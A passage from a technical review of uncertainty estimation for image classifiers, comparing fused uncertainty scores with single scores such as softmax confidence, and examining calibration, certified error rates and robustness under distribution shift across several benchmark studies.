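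Replacing the fitted curve with a straight line made the results much less predictable. On iNaturalist, the linear version cut the error by 23.6 points with KNN but raised it by 34.4 with ASH. The non-linear version avoids such large losses but also misses some large gains. With MaxLogit, for example, the linear version reduced calibration error on corrupted images by 26.2 points, compared with 0.4 for the non-linear one.

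A further weakness is that the relabelled images are all familiar. The curve learns where the top 5% of familiar images begin, but its values for far more unusual images are extrapolated. The new labels also come from the epistemic score itself, so they provide no evidence that high scores go with wrong answers. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz suggest that one could also relabel the classifier's confident mistakes as "none of these" when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

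U2C works with any classifier that outputs logits, so it could use Gaussian-process variance as the epistemic score alongside SNGP's unadjusted logits. Adding dropout and Fisher information would be harder. The curve could take all three scores as inputs, but the developer would still need a rule that fuses them to choose the most uncertain 5% of held-out images.

### VecUQ-OT

The method that Kotelevskii and colleagues propose, VecUQ-OT, accepts any number of scores. It treats an image's scores as the coordinates of a point and ranks the points using optimal transport, which matches one cloud of points to another while keeping the total squared distance moved as small as possible. It needs only unlabelled familiar images:

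1. Compute the $m$ scores of each held-out image and rescale each score to run from 0 to 1.
2. Add outer anchor points to represent unusual images. At each anchor, every score is either 0 or five times its largest held-out value, and at least one is not 0. Three scores give seven anchors, such as (5, 0, 0), (5, 5, 0) and (5, 5, 5).
3. Spread reference points $r_j$ evenly over a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1.
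4. Find a transport plan that matches the held-out points and anchors to the reference points. An entropy term lets each point divide its weight among several reference points, which makes the calculation faster and the result smoother.
5. For a new image with scores $s$, take a weighted average of the reference points and use its distance from zero as the uncertainty:

$$R(s) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j, \qquad w_j \propto v_j \exp\bigl(-\|s - r_j\|^2/\epsilon\bigr), \qquad u = \|R(s)\|$$

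Here $v_j$ comes from the transport plan and $\epsilon$ controls the smoothing. With only one score, the procedure should leave the ranking unchanged. Kotelevskii and colleagues confirmed this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the AUROC was 0.9047 before and after. Repeating the same score five times or adding constant scores did not change it either.

Using distance from zero reduces cancellation but does not prevent it. If the scores are independent and there is no smoothing, the method converts each score to its quantile rank and takes the square root of the sum of the squared ranks. The unseen object from the three-image example had ranks of 0.34, 0.12 and 1.00, so its distance is 1.06. This is higher than the distance for about 62% of familiar images, whereas its average rank is higher than for 47% of them. A system that rejects only the most uncertain 5% would still accept the object.

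Kotelevskii and colleagues added the anchors because they expected very unusual images to end up near the middle of the reference points. With squared distances, the formula instead places these images near the outer reference points. For example, with a single score, reference points at 0 and 1 with equal $v_j$, and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the point at 1 gets about 7 times the weight of the point at 0 when the score is 1, and about 66 million times the weight when the score is 5. This would explain why removing the anchors changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001 in their best configuration. The limitation is instead saturation, because no image can go beyond the edge of the cube, however unusual it is.

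The image tests used ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Three of the four scores came from the ensemble's predictions and measured total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The fourth was the Mahalanobis distance. These are the averages over datasets:

| Task | VecUQ-OT | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection, AUROC | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.661 |
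| Misclassification detection, AUROC | 0.880 | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.857 | 0.639 |
| Selective prediction, area under the accuracy–coverage curve | 0.933 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.822 |

The benefit of fusion is robustness to a bad component. With TinyImageNet as the in-distribution dataset and artistic renditions as the out-of-distribution images, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.405, worse than guessing, but the fused score reached 0.835, close to the best component's 0.837. Fusion does not usefully raise peak performance, since total uncertainty alone does about as well on every task.

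This robustness may not carry over to a combination of dropout, Fisher information and Gaussian-process variance. In these tests, three related scores could outweigh one bad one, whereas a bad score would make up a third of the new combination. The main image results also compare VecUQ-OT only with its own components, so they do not show whether a plain average of the same rescaled scores would have been just as robust.

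One row in the September 2025 version of the paper looks suspicious. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the OOD data, the fused, total and epistemic scores all have an AUROC of exactly 1.000, while the aleatoric score reaches 0.810. In another test on the same pair of datasets, five versions of total uncertainty, one of them fused, score between 0.926 and 0.947. A numerical problem is a plausible cause of the perfect scores. Without this row, the fused score averages 0.858 on OOD detection and still leads total uncertainty by less than 0.002, but its lead over the aleatoric score falls from 0.026 to 0.006.

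Scaling still matters. When Kotelevskii and colleagues used one minimum and maximum for all the scores instead of rescaling each separately, the AUROC on artistic renditions fell from 0.835 to about 0.42, probably because the Mahalanobis values were so much larger than the others. Fusion can also do worse than a single component on the task that component does well. In a synthetic example with two classes, MSP had an AUROC of 0.766 for detecting errors and 0.099 for detecting OOD points, while the Mahalanobis distance had 0.445 and 1.000. The fused score had 0.710 and 1.000. Its slightly worse error detection is worth accepting if the user expects OOD inputs, but not if all the images will be familiar.

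### Bayes' rule in FUSE

*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) combines two uncertainties in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. For the input uncertainty, a Gaussian process turns the model's fixed internal representations of the image and the question into distributions, whose spread gives a score $s$. For the output uncertainty, the model answers the same question 50 times, and the score $V$ is high when the answers differ in meaning.

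FUSE assumes that both scores reflect a single hidden level of uncertainty $u$. Before the model answers, $u$ has a normal distribution with mean $m_0 = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 s$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Given $u$, the evidence $V$ from $n$ answers has mean $a + nu$ and variance $\tau^2$, so it provides the estimate $\hat u = (V-a)/n$ with variance $\tau^2/n^2$. Bayes' rule then gives the average

$$m = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + \hat u\, n^2/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n^2/\tau^2}$$

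If the uncertainty estimated from the input is 1 with variance 1, and the uncertainty estimated from the answers is 3 with variance 0.25, the second estimate gets four times the weight and the combined estimate is 2.6. The final score is the combined estimate plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

When the two variances are the same for every question, this average is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Bayes' rule makes the fusion non-linear only if the variances vary between inputs, so that the less reliable score gets less weight on that input. FUSE is therefore better evidence for combining two sources of uncertainty than for combining them non-linearly. The formula also contains $n^2$, which is 2,500 with 50 answers, so the input score matters only if $\sigma_0^2$ is small.

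Zhang and Carlone tested FUSE on three sets of questions with LLaVA, an open vision-language model. A separate set of 500 labelled questions served to fit the prior and choose the threshold for answering. The table compares FUSE with UMPIRE, the strongest existing method in the test, which uses only the diversity and probabilities of the answers. It gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Method | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
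|---|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| FUSE | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| FUSE without answer weights | 0.864 | 0.750 | 0.774 |

The full method beats UMPIRE on all three sets. Almost all of the gain disappears in the last row, where the method still combines both sources of uncertainty but no longer gives more weight to answers the model assigns low probability. The improvement therefore depends on how FUSE measures the diversity of the answers, and these figures do not isolate the contribution of the input score.

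For a plain image classifier, dropout passes could replace the repeated answers, and Gaussian-process variance the input score. The calculation takes little compute and would work just as well, but FUSE's derivation of the evidence formula would not apply, because it relies on the geometry of many answer vectors. A developer would have to use labelled images to fit the relation between dropout variance and the hidden uncertainty, much as logistic regression fits its weights.

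Bayes' rule in this form also assumes that the errors of the two scores are independent once $u$ is known. This assumption is doubtful for a Laplace variance and a Gaussian-process variance from the same last layer, since they share a formula. Suppose both are copies of one measurement with variance 1, and the prior variance is also 1. The measurement should get a weight of one half, but treating the copies as independent raises the weight to two thirds and makes the result look more certain than it is.

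## The case for a single well-chosen score

The simplest alternative to fusion is to use one score alone, usually MSP or entropy. A second score from the same network often repeats much of what the first one measures. Its added information must outweigh the noise it brings, the labelled images needed to fit its weight and the extra computation. Supporters of a single score argue that a second score rarely does this when the goal is to find a classifier's errors, because softmax scores already find them well.

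### A direct test with feature distance

Gogulapati tested whether adding a distance score improves on MSP and entropy alone. The classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 images, reached 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The distance score puts the network's 512 features on a common scale and measures how far an image lies from the average of its predicted class. Gogulapati computed the class averages from 1,000 labelled images and used another 1,000, which included only 76 errors, to fit two logistic regressions, one on MSP and entropy and one on all three scores.

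The test set had 10,000 images, of which the classifier got 708 wrong. The last three columns count the errors among the predictions that each score trusts most:

| Score | AUROC | AURC | Errors in top 5,000 | Errors in top 8,000 | Errors in top 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 | 0.00860 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 0.00857 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.9235 | 0.00856 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
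| Distance | 0.8224 | 0.01845 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| All three | 0.8814 | 0.01357 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Adding the distance score lowered the AUROC by 0.042. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for this drop, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Most of the harm was among the most trusted predictions, where combining the scores let through 34 errors instead of 8. The difference almost disappeared once the system accepted 90% of the images.

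Gogulapati suggests three explanations without testing them. Distance may mostly repeat information already in the softmax output, the distance measure used may be too crude, or logistic regression may be a poor way to set the weights.

Overlap between the scores can't fully explain the loss. Distance and MSP had only a moderate rank correlation, about 0.39. If the scores were normally distributed and had this correlation among both errors and correct answers, the best weights would raise the AUROC to about 0.931. Distance therefore had little to add, but a good combination should not have done worse than entropy alone.

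The fitted weights are a more likely reason. MSP is very skewed, averaging 0.981 on the images used for fitting, so small differences near 1 hardly affect the weighted sum. Suppose two images have MSPs of 0.999 and 0.99, with the remaining probability on one other class. Under the fitted weights, the first image ranks as less trustworthy if it lies more than 0.64 standard deviations further from its class average than the second does from its own. Ordinary images often differ by that much, so distance reorders many confident predictions.

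SIRC tries to avoid this problem by giving the second score almost no influence within its normal range. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this weighted sum than against every use of distance. It also illustrates Meisner and colleagues' warning that logistic regression can produce a combination with a lower AUROC than one of its components. Adding distance did not make the fused scores worse as probabilities, since their calibration error was 0.019 with distance and 0.026 without it.

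### Certified error rates

Gogulapati also measured how many predictions each score allows a system to accept while guaranteeing a maximum error rate. The guarantee uses a Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose a threshold accepts $m$ calibration images, $k$ of which the classifier gets wrong. The bound $U$ is the true error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability $\delta$:

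$$P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(m, U) \le k\bigr) = \delta$$

With no errors, this simplifies to $U = 1 - \delta^{1/m}$. A single threshold chosen in advance would then need 59 accepted images, all classified correctly, to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

The experiment compared five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three calibration sizes, which makes 315 rules. For all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each gets $\delta = 0.05/315$, or about 0.00016. A rule then needs 171 accepted images without an error, or 220 with one error. For each score, the procedure picks the certified rule that accepts the most calibration images. At a 5% target, these rules accepted the following shares of the test images:

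| Calibration images | Entropy | All three scores | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.84% | Not certified | Not certified |
| 500 | 80.56% | 67.67% | Not certified |
| 1,000 | 84.82% | 80.61% | 61.96% |

A poor ranking hurts here because every error among the accepted images raises the bound. With 1,000 calibration images, the error rates on the test set were 2.05% for entropy and 2.21% for the fusion, both well below the target. At a 10% target, the two scores accepted almost the same share of images, about 94%, but that target is easy to meet for a classifier whose overall error rate is 7.08%.

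The result for 250 images was partly luck, because entropy could easily have failed too. Its rule accepted 178 calibration images, all classified correctly. The same rule had an error rate of 0.65% on the test set, and at that rate 178 accepted images would contain no errors only about 31% of the time. For the fusion at 70% coverage, the chance of no errors would be about 6%, so it was likely to fail with so few images.

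The comparison favours the fusion in another respect, because the fusion used 2,000 labelled images for its class averages and weights in addition to the calibration images. A developer using entropy could have added those 2,000 images to the calibration set, which would have tightened the bound.

This is still a small study by one author, with one training run, one architecture and one dataset. All the images were clean, and the guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the calibration images. The distance score ignores correlations between features and treats each class as a single cluster. The experiment did not include dropout, Fisher information or Gaussian-process variance, so it shows how adding a weak score can do harm but does not show that these three would.

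### Larger benchmarks

The failure-detection benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues covers more datasets and includes dropout. They ran 50 dropout passes per image on convolutional networks, then scored the results by the MSP of the average prediction and by mutual information. They also measured Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 on ordinary test images, so lower is better:

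| Dataset | MSP | Dropout, average MSP | Dropout, mutual information | Transformer, MSP | Transformer, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 86.1 | 188 |
| ImageNet objects in broad groups | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
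| House numbers | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 | 4.02 | 5.21 |

Using dropout to average predictions helped on all six datasets. Mutual information did worse than the averaged MSP on all six and beat the MSP of a single ordinary pass on only two. Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on all six.

Cattelan and Silva, in *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods*, isolate this effect by keeping the predictions fixed and changing only the score. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they averaged the predictions of ten dropout passes or an ensemble of four networks, then ranked the averaged predictions by MSP, entropy, mutual information and two kinds of variance. For dropout, MSP performed as well as the measures of disagreement or better. They conclude that dropout helps selective prediction by acting as a kind of ensemble, and that its Bayesian interpretation is not essential. A developer who runs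 dropout passes may therefore do better to use the average prediction than to add the variance across passes to a combined score.

In the widest comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods, including dropout, SNGP and a last-layer Laplace approximation. On ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 with five training runs per method. Most methods' AUROC for detecting errors was within 0.014 of an ordinary network's, even though the benchmark used the best of up to 14 ways to turn each method's output into a score. Newer methods did no better than dropout or ensembles.

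The Laplace approximation ranked errors only as well as the ordinary network did, but its calibration error was much lower. Two evidential methods ranked errors considerably better, but their classifiers were less accurate, and the methods lost their advantage in selective prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues consider selective prediction nearly saturated, with only a few methods beating the ordinary network.

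A more recent comparison suggests that adding networks might be a better use of the available computing power. Lafage and colleagues trained three vision transformers on ImageNet and averaged their predictions. The ensemble could classify 67.6% of the images while keeping the error rate at 5%, compared with 64.2% for one network. Part of the gain came from the ensemble's higher overall accuracy, which was 82.2% compared with 80.7% for one network.

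In another of their experiments, a network classified every pixel of a driving scene. Using ten dropout passes worsened AURC from 0.79% to 1.01%, partly because it made the network less accurate, but improved the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar objects from 81.3% to 83.2%.

These benchmarks mostly test scores one at a time. In them, few scores beat MSP at finding errors, but two scores with the same AUROC could still detect different errors.

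### Measured overlap

For each of twelve methods that output a distribution over predictions, Mucsányi and colleagues computed an aleatoric and an epistemic uncertainty score and compared how the two ranked the same images. The rank correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images, which gives a network less chance to learn about them. The paper estimates that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The remaining correlation suggests that splitting one method's output into two scores provides little independent information.

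Each of the high correlations is between two scores from a single method, so they do not show that dropout overlaps with distance. In the paper's comparison between different methods, Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary network's score had a correlation of only 0.15, which suggests little overlap. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend pairing these two scores to separate the kinds of uncertainty.

Adding a second score that correlates weakly with the first helps only if the second score also carries information about the task. On ordinary ImageNet images, Mahalanobis distance could not separate right predictions from wrong ones, so adding it to MSP would mostly add noise to error detection. Of the three estimators, Gaussian-process variance and last-layer Laplace variance are likely to be the most correlated, because they share a formula.

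On nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet. Gogulapati's result and the CIFAR-10 results that favour fusion may therefore not hold for larger datasets.

### Perturbation consistency

Another way to get a second score is to make small changes to the image and check whether the prediction survives. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, test this idea with six changes: a slight rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. If $S$ is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same, and $D$ is the average change in the top probability, the consistency score is

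$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

The score resembles dropout, but it disturbs the image instead of the network. It detected errors on clean images less well than MSP in every group of networks. Three of the groups had these AUROCs:

| Networks | MSP | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer trained on the task | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer trained on the task | 0.891 | 0.855 |
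| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |

Combining the scores did not help either. Adding $S$ to a logistic regression that used MSP and the gap between the two largest logits raised the AUROC by 0.001, and adding both $S$ and $D$ lowered it by 0.001.

Kalita and Singh explain the lack of improvement with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits on the original image, and $\Delta$ the list of changes in the logits after a perturbation. The predicted class can change only if

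$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the gap between the top two is 3. The smallest change that makes them equal lowers the first by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5, which has a Euclidean length of about 2.12.

The ordinary prediction already contains the gap, so the perturbations can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits move by different amounts. To test this, Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar gaps and checked whether the size of the movement separated right predictions from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to guessing.

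The same reasoning applies to dropout. Two images with the same logits can have very different dropout spreads, as the four-feature example showed, but the spread improves error detection only if it tends to be larger when the prediction is wrong. The experiments changed the images instead of the network, so they don't establish whether dropout spread helps detect errors.

Averaging again worked better than measuring disagreement. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over shifted and mirrored copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. But when Lafage and colleagues averaged a vision transformer's predictions over altered copies of each image, its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.1%.

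Consistency did add information when noise had made the classifier overconfident. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score beat the logit gap by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Blurring was the best single check, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

The benefit of combining consistency with confidence on these noisy images depended on the data used to fit the weights:

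| Labelled images used for fitting | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other types of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Only corruptions other than noise | 0.002 |

The gain was large only when the developer already had labelled examples of similar noise. This supports fusion for a known problem, such as a camera that often produces grainy pictures, but not as a general defence against unseen shifts.

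Consistency also helped detect adversarial images. At the smallest attack strength, it separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP, whose values the attack had raised. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could reduce its AUROC to 0.09 at twice that strength, but only 6% of these attacks still changed the prediction.

### What the extra scores cost

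Combining scores takes almost no time once they are available. On the graphics card that Gogulapati used, an ordinary prediction took 0.268 milliseconds and the fusion step 0.008. Most of the cost lies in computing the scores:

| Score | Preparation | Cost for each image |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | None beyond the prediction |
| Dropout with $T$ passes | Train with dropout | $T$ extra passes |
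| Fisher sketch | One pass through the training images with gradients | About 5 to 13 times an ordinary prediction in the SCOD test |
| Gaussian-process output layer | Replace the last layer and retrain | About one ordinary prediction |

Ten dropout passes run one after another would take 2.7 milliseconds at Gogulapati's speed, and 50 would take 13.4. The actual slowdown can exceed the number of passes. The consistency score needs seven passes, one on the original image and six on altered copies, but Kalita and Singh measured slowdowns of 7.9 to 15.2 times.

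The Fisher sketch also uses a lot of memory. The 12 directions that SCOD stored for its CIFAR-10 network take about 330 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A Gaussian-process layer with 1,024 random features needs only about 4 megabytes for one covariance matrix, though a separate matrix for each of 1,000 classes would need about 4 gigabytes. The layer's main drawback is that it requires retraining. Lafage and colleagues left Gaussian processes out of their library because they are hard to scale to larger models.

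Restricting all three methods to the last layer would remove most of the computation for each image. But feature collapse in the earlier layers would then affect all three scores.

### The reply from supporters of fusion

Supporters of fusion can answer that most of this evidence comes from detecting errors on clean images, where a second score has the least to add. MSP works well there because most errors are close decisions between two classes, which the softmax probabilities reflect. It is known to be weak on unfamiliar objects, and Gogulapati's test set contained no images from new classes. The same contrast appears in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, where methods that were nearly tied at detecting errors differed greatly at distinguishing corrupted images from clean ones.

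Those who prefer a single score can reply that a developer who expects unfamiliar images should choose a score suited to such images. Fusion does not guarantee a gain in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection either. VecUQ-OT's average lead over its best component on that task was only about 0.002.

A single score is harder to defend when the system must reject both errors and unfamiliar images. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance was the best method for detecting corrupted images but useless for finding errors among clean ones. The researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption one level stronger.

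## Whether the scores hold up under distribution shift

Developers usually set the scaling, weights and threshold of a confidence score on held-out images that resemble the training images. Supporters of fusion assume that these settings still work when the images change, while supporters of a single score assume that the score that worked best on the held-out images is still a good choice. Either assumption can fail, so results on images that resemble the training set cannot show which approach works better under distribution shift.

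### Calibration as corruption grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an early large test, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. Every method, including dropout with 128 passes and ensembles of ten networks, became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew.

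Good calibration on clean images did not predict good calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling had a low calibration error on clean and slightly corrupted images, but the error rose steeply with stronger corruption. Dropout stayed better calibrated, and ensembles stayed the best calibrated. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come just from their size.

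Two of the results are for versions of the estimators that need less computation. Dropout applied only before the last layer, which lets the earlier layers run only once, did worse than an ordinary network on both corrupted images and house numbers. Dropout may therefore lose its advantage under shift when it is limited to the last layer. A Gaussian process used as the last layer did no better than last-layer dropout. The paper describes no constraint to prevent feature collapse in that network, which may have limited the Gaussian process.

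The methods ranked similarly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but quite differently on handwritten digits. Some of the evidence for Fisher-based scores comes from digits, which is a reason for caution about them.

### Ranking errors on shifted images

A badly calibrated score can still rank errors well. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested ranking directly, with a focus on methods that need only one pass through the network. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They also tested networks that classify every pixel of a street scene, first on corrupted photographs and then in a driving simulator where the sun set and the rain grew heavier. These are the AUROCs for separating right predictions from wrong ones, averaged over five training runs:

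| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street photographs, corrupted | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score of an ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

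DDU, or Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training features and treats an image as uncertain if its features fall in a sparse region. In all four tests, it was the worst of the five scores in the table at finding errors, and in the simulator it was worse than guessing. Yet Postels and colleagues report that the single-pass methods as a group were competitive at detecting OOD images. They attribute this to features containing much information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct.

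Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, use a simple example to show that distance from the training data does not always signal a likely error. Suppose a classifier separates two classes along a line. If its training data lie near the boundary, it will also classify distant points well. If its training data lie only at the two ends, it may do badly in the middle. New points can be equally far from the training data in both cases, but errors are likely only in the second.

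SNGP did much better than DDU in this test, but its score came from its logits, not from the Gaussian-process variance alone. Postels and colleagues think SNGP did better because its score used the predictions. A fused score that takes only the variance from SNGP may therefore perform more like DDU than these results suggest.

Dropout clearly beat the ordinary network in three of the tests but lost slightly in the simulator, which had the most realistic shift. SNGP also scored slightly below the ordinary network there (0.853 against 0.854), although the paper describes it as consistently better than softmax entropy. The classifiers in the table reached 88% to 91% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, which is weak by current standards.

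The CIFAR figures also pool clean images with all five strengths of corruption. A score can do well on this mixture just by rising with corruption strength, because stronger corruption causes more errors. This should have helped a density score like DDU, which makes its poor result more striking.

### Newer studies

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* shows how much the result can depend on what the network learned. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained 160 networks on fetal ultrasound images, using eight uncertainty methods, four classification tasks and five random seeds. The clinically useful task was to recognise whether an image shows the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. The other three were to identify the scanner, the type of image and the mother's body-mass group.

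For almost every method, networks trained to identify the scanner were best at detecting images from other hospitals, including lower-quality images from simpler machines in Africa. A scanner classifier has to use texture and noise, which an anatomy classifier can ignore. Networks trained to recognise anatomy were by far the best at detecting images of other body parts from the original source.

The result changed again when the researchers used the scores for selective prediction. They let the anatomy classifier abstain on its most uncertain images and measured its accuracy on the rest. Uncertainty from the anatomy networks now generally worked better than uncertainty from the scanner networks, even on images from other hospitals. Adding a strong OOD score to a confidence score could therefore make abstention worse, because the classifier may still be right about an image from a new scanner.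 The eight methods included dropout and DDU but not a Gaussian process or a Fisher-based score.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested small classifiers for satellite images, built on features from large pretrained networks. With heavy cloud added to the images, one classifier had a calibration error of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not reduce it (0.403). An ensemble helped somewhat, and a Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. The Gaussian process did worse than this in the 2019 benchmark, and the pretrained features may explain the difference. This test measured calibration, so it does not show that the variance ranks errors well.

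Fitting on clean images can also worsen calibration on corrupted ones. For EVA, a recent vision model, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption strengths and by 0.034 at the fifth. A likely reason is that many recent models are underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raises their confidence. Strong corruption then lowers their accuracy, so their original, lower confidence would have been better calibrated.

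Even when dropout's uncertainty rises under shift, it can rise too little. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, compared dropout with a method that randomly skips whole blocks of a network. They tested object detectors, which locate and label several objects in a picture, so the numbers do not carry over directly to image classifiers. As the pictures changed from ordinary photographs to cartoons, sketches and tattoos, accuracy fell sharply but predictive entropy rose only slightly, with almost identical results for the two methods. An entropy threshold set on ordinary photographs would therefore let through many more errors on the other pictures.

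### Three ways a fused score can fail

In a fused score, the constants that scale each score, the weights, and the threshold for accepting a prediction can each go wrong separately. The invented covariance example used earlier to compare weights can illustrate all three. Its best weights were 1.5 for dropout, 0 for Fisher information and 0.5 for the Gaussian process, which gave an AUROC of 0.868 on clean images.

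Suppose a new camera makes the Gaussian-process score vary five times as much as before, without separating errors from correct answers any better. The old scaling constants now give it five times its intended weight, and the combined score's AUROC falls from 0.868 to 0.802. If the camera instead adds the same amount to every image's score, the ranking among the new images does not change, but the system will reject more of them.

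**Weights.** Now suppose the scales stay the same but the scores change in usefulness. On clean images, dropout scores are 1.5 standard deviations higher for errors than for correct answers, and Gaussian-process scores are 0.5 higher. Let the shift reduce the first gap to 0.3 and raise the second to 2.0. With the weights frozen, the gap in the fused score is

$$1.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 2.0 = 1.45$$

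The fused score has a variance of $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$ in each group, so its AUROC is $\Phi(1.45/\sqrt{5})$, or 0.742. The alternatives compare as follows, assuming that the Fisher gap shrinks in proportion to the dropout gap:

| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone | 0.856 | 0.584 |
| Gaussian process alone | 0.638 | 0.921 |
| Fused, weights fitted on clean images | 0.868 | 0.742 |
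| Fused, weights refitted on the shifted images | – | 0.924 |

The frozen combination does far worse than the Gaussian process alone. However, a developer with only clean images would have chosen dropout as the single score, and dropout falls to 0.584 under shift. The combination still provides some protection compared with dropout.

The direction of this shift is an assumption. On the corrupted CIFAR images, dropout ranked errors better than SNGP did, and a shift in that direction would favour the weights fitted on clean images.

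A threshold can fail even if the ranking stays equally good. Suppose the system uses the frozen weights and a threshold that rejects 5% of correct answers on clean images. If 4% of the clean predictions are wrong, the error rate among accepted predictions is 2.3%. If the shift raises the share of wrong predictions to 20% without changing the score distributions of correct and wrong predictions, that error rate rises to 12.1%. With the weaker dropout and stronger Gaussian-process gaps, it rises to 16.8%. AUROC would show only the effect of the changed gaps, because it does not depend on the threshold or on how common errors are.

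### Why guarantees lapse

A certified error rate, such as the Clopper–Pearson bound in Gogulapati's experiment, assumes that the calibration images are a random sample of the images the system will classify. If the system is used on images from another source, the bound is still valid for the original source but may not hold for the new one. Collecting more calibration images from the original source would make the bound more precise without fixing this problem.

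Suppose a system has a certified error rate of at most 5%, but a tenth of the predictions it accepts in use are for objects from new classes. Those predictions are all wrong, so the overall error rate could be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, and the calibration data would not show the increase.

The guarantee can sometimes hold when the proportions of different kinds of images change. Suppose 90% of the calibration images are sharp, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are blurred, with an error rate of 20%. The average error rate is 3.8%, and it rises to 18.2% if 90% of the images in use are blurred. A developer who knows the new proportions can reweight the calibration images to get the right estimate. But with 1,000 calibration images, most of that estimate would depend on the 100 blurred ones. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of image that is missing from the calibration set.

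### Fitting on synthetic corruptions

One remedy is to fit the weights on corrupted held-out images, but the weights may then suit only those corruptions. In Kalita and Singh's perturbation test, the gain on noisy images almost disappeared when the images used for fitting had only other kinds of corruption. Synthetic corruptions also add no new classes, so they are little help in deciding how much weight a distance score needs to detect unfamiliar objects.

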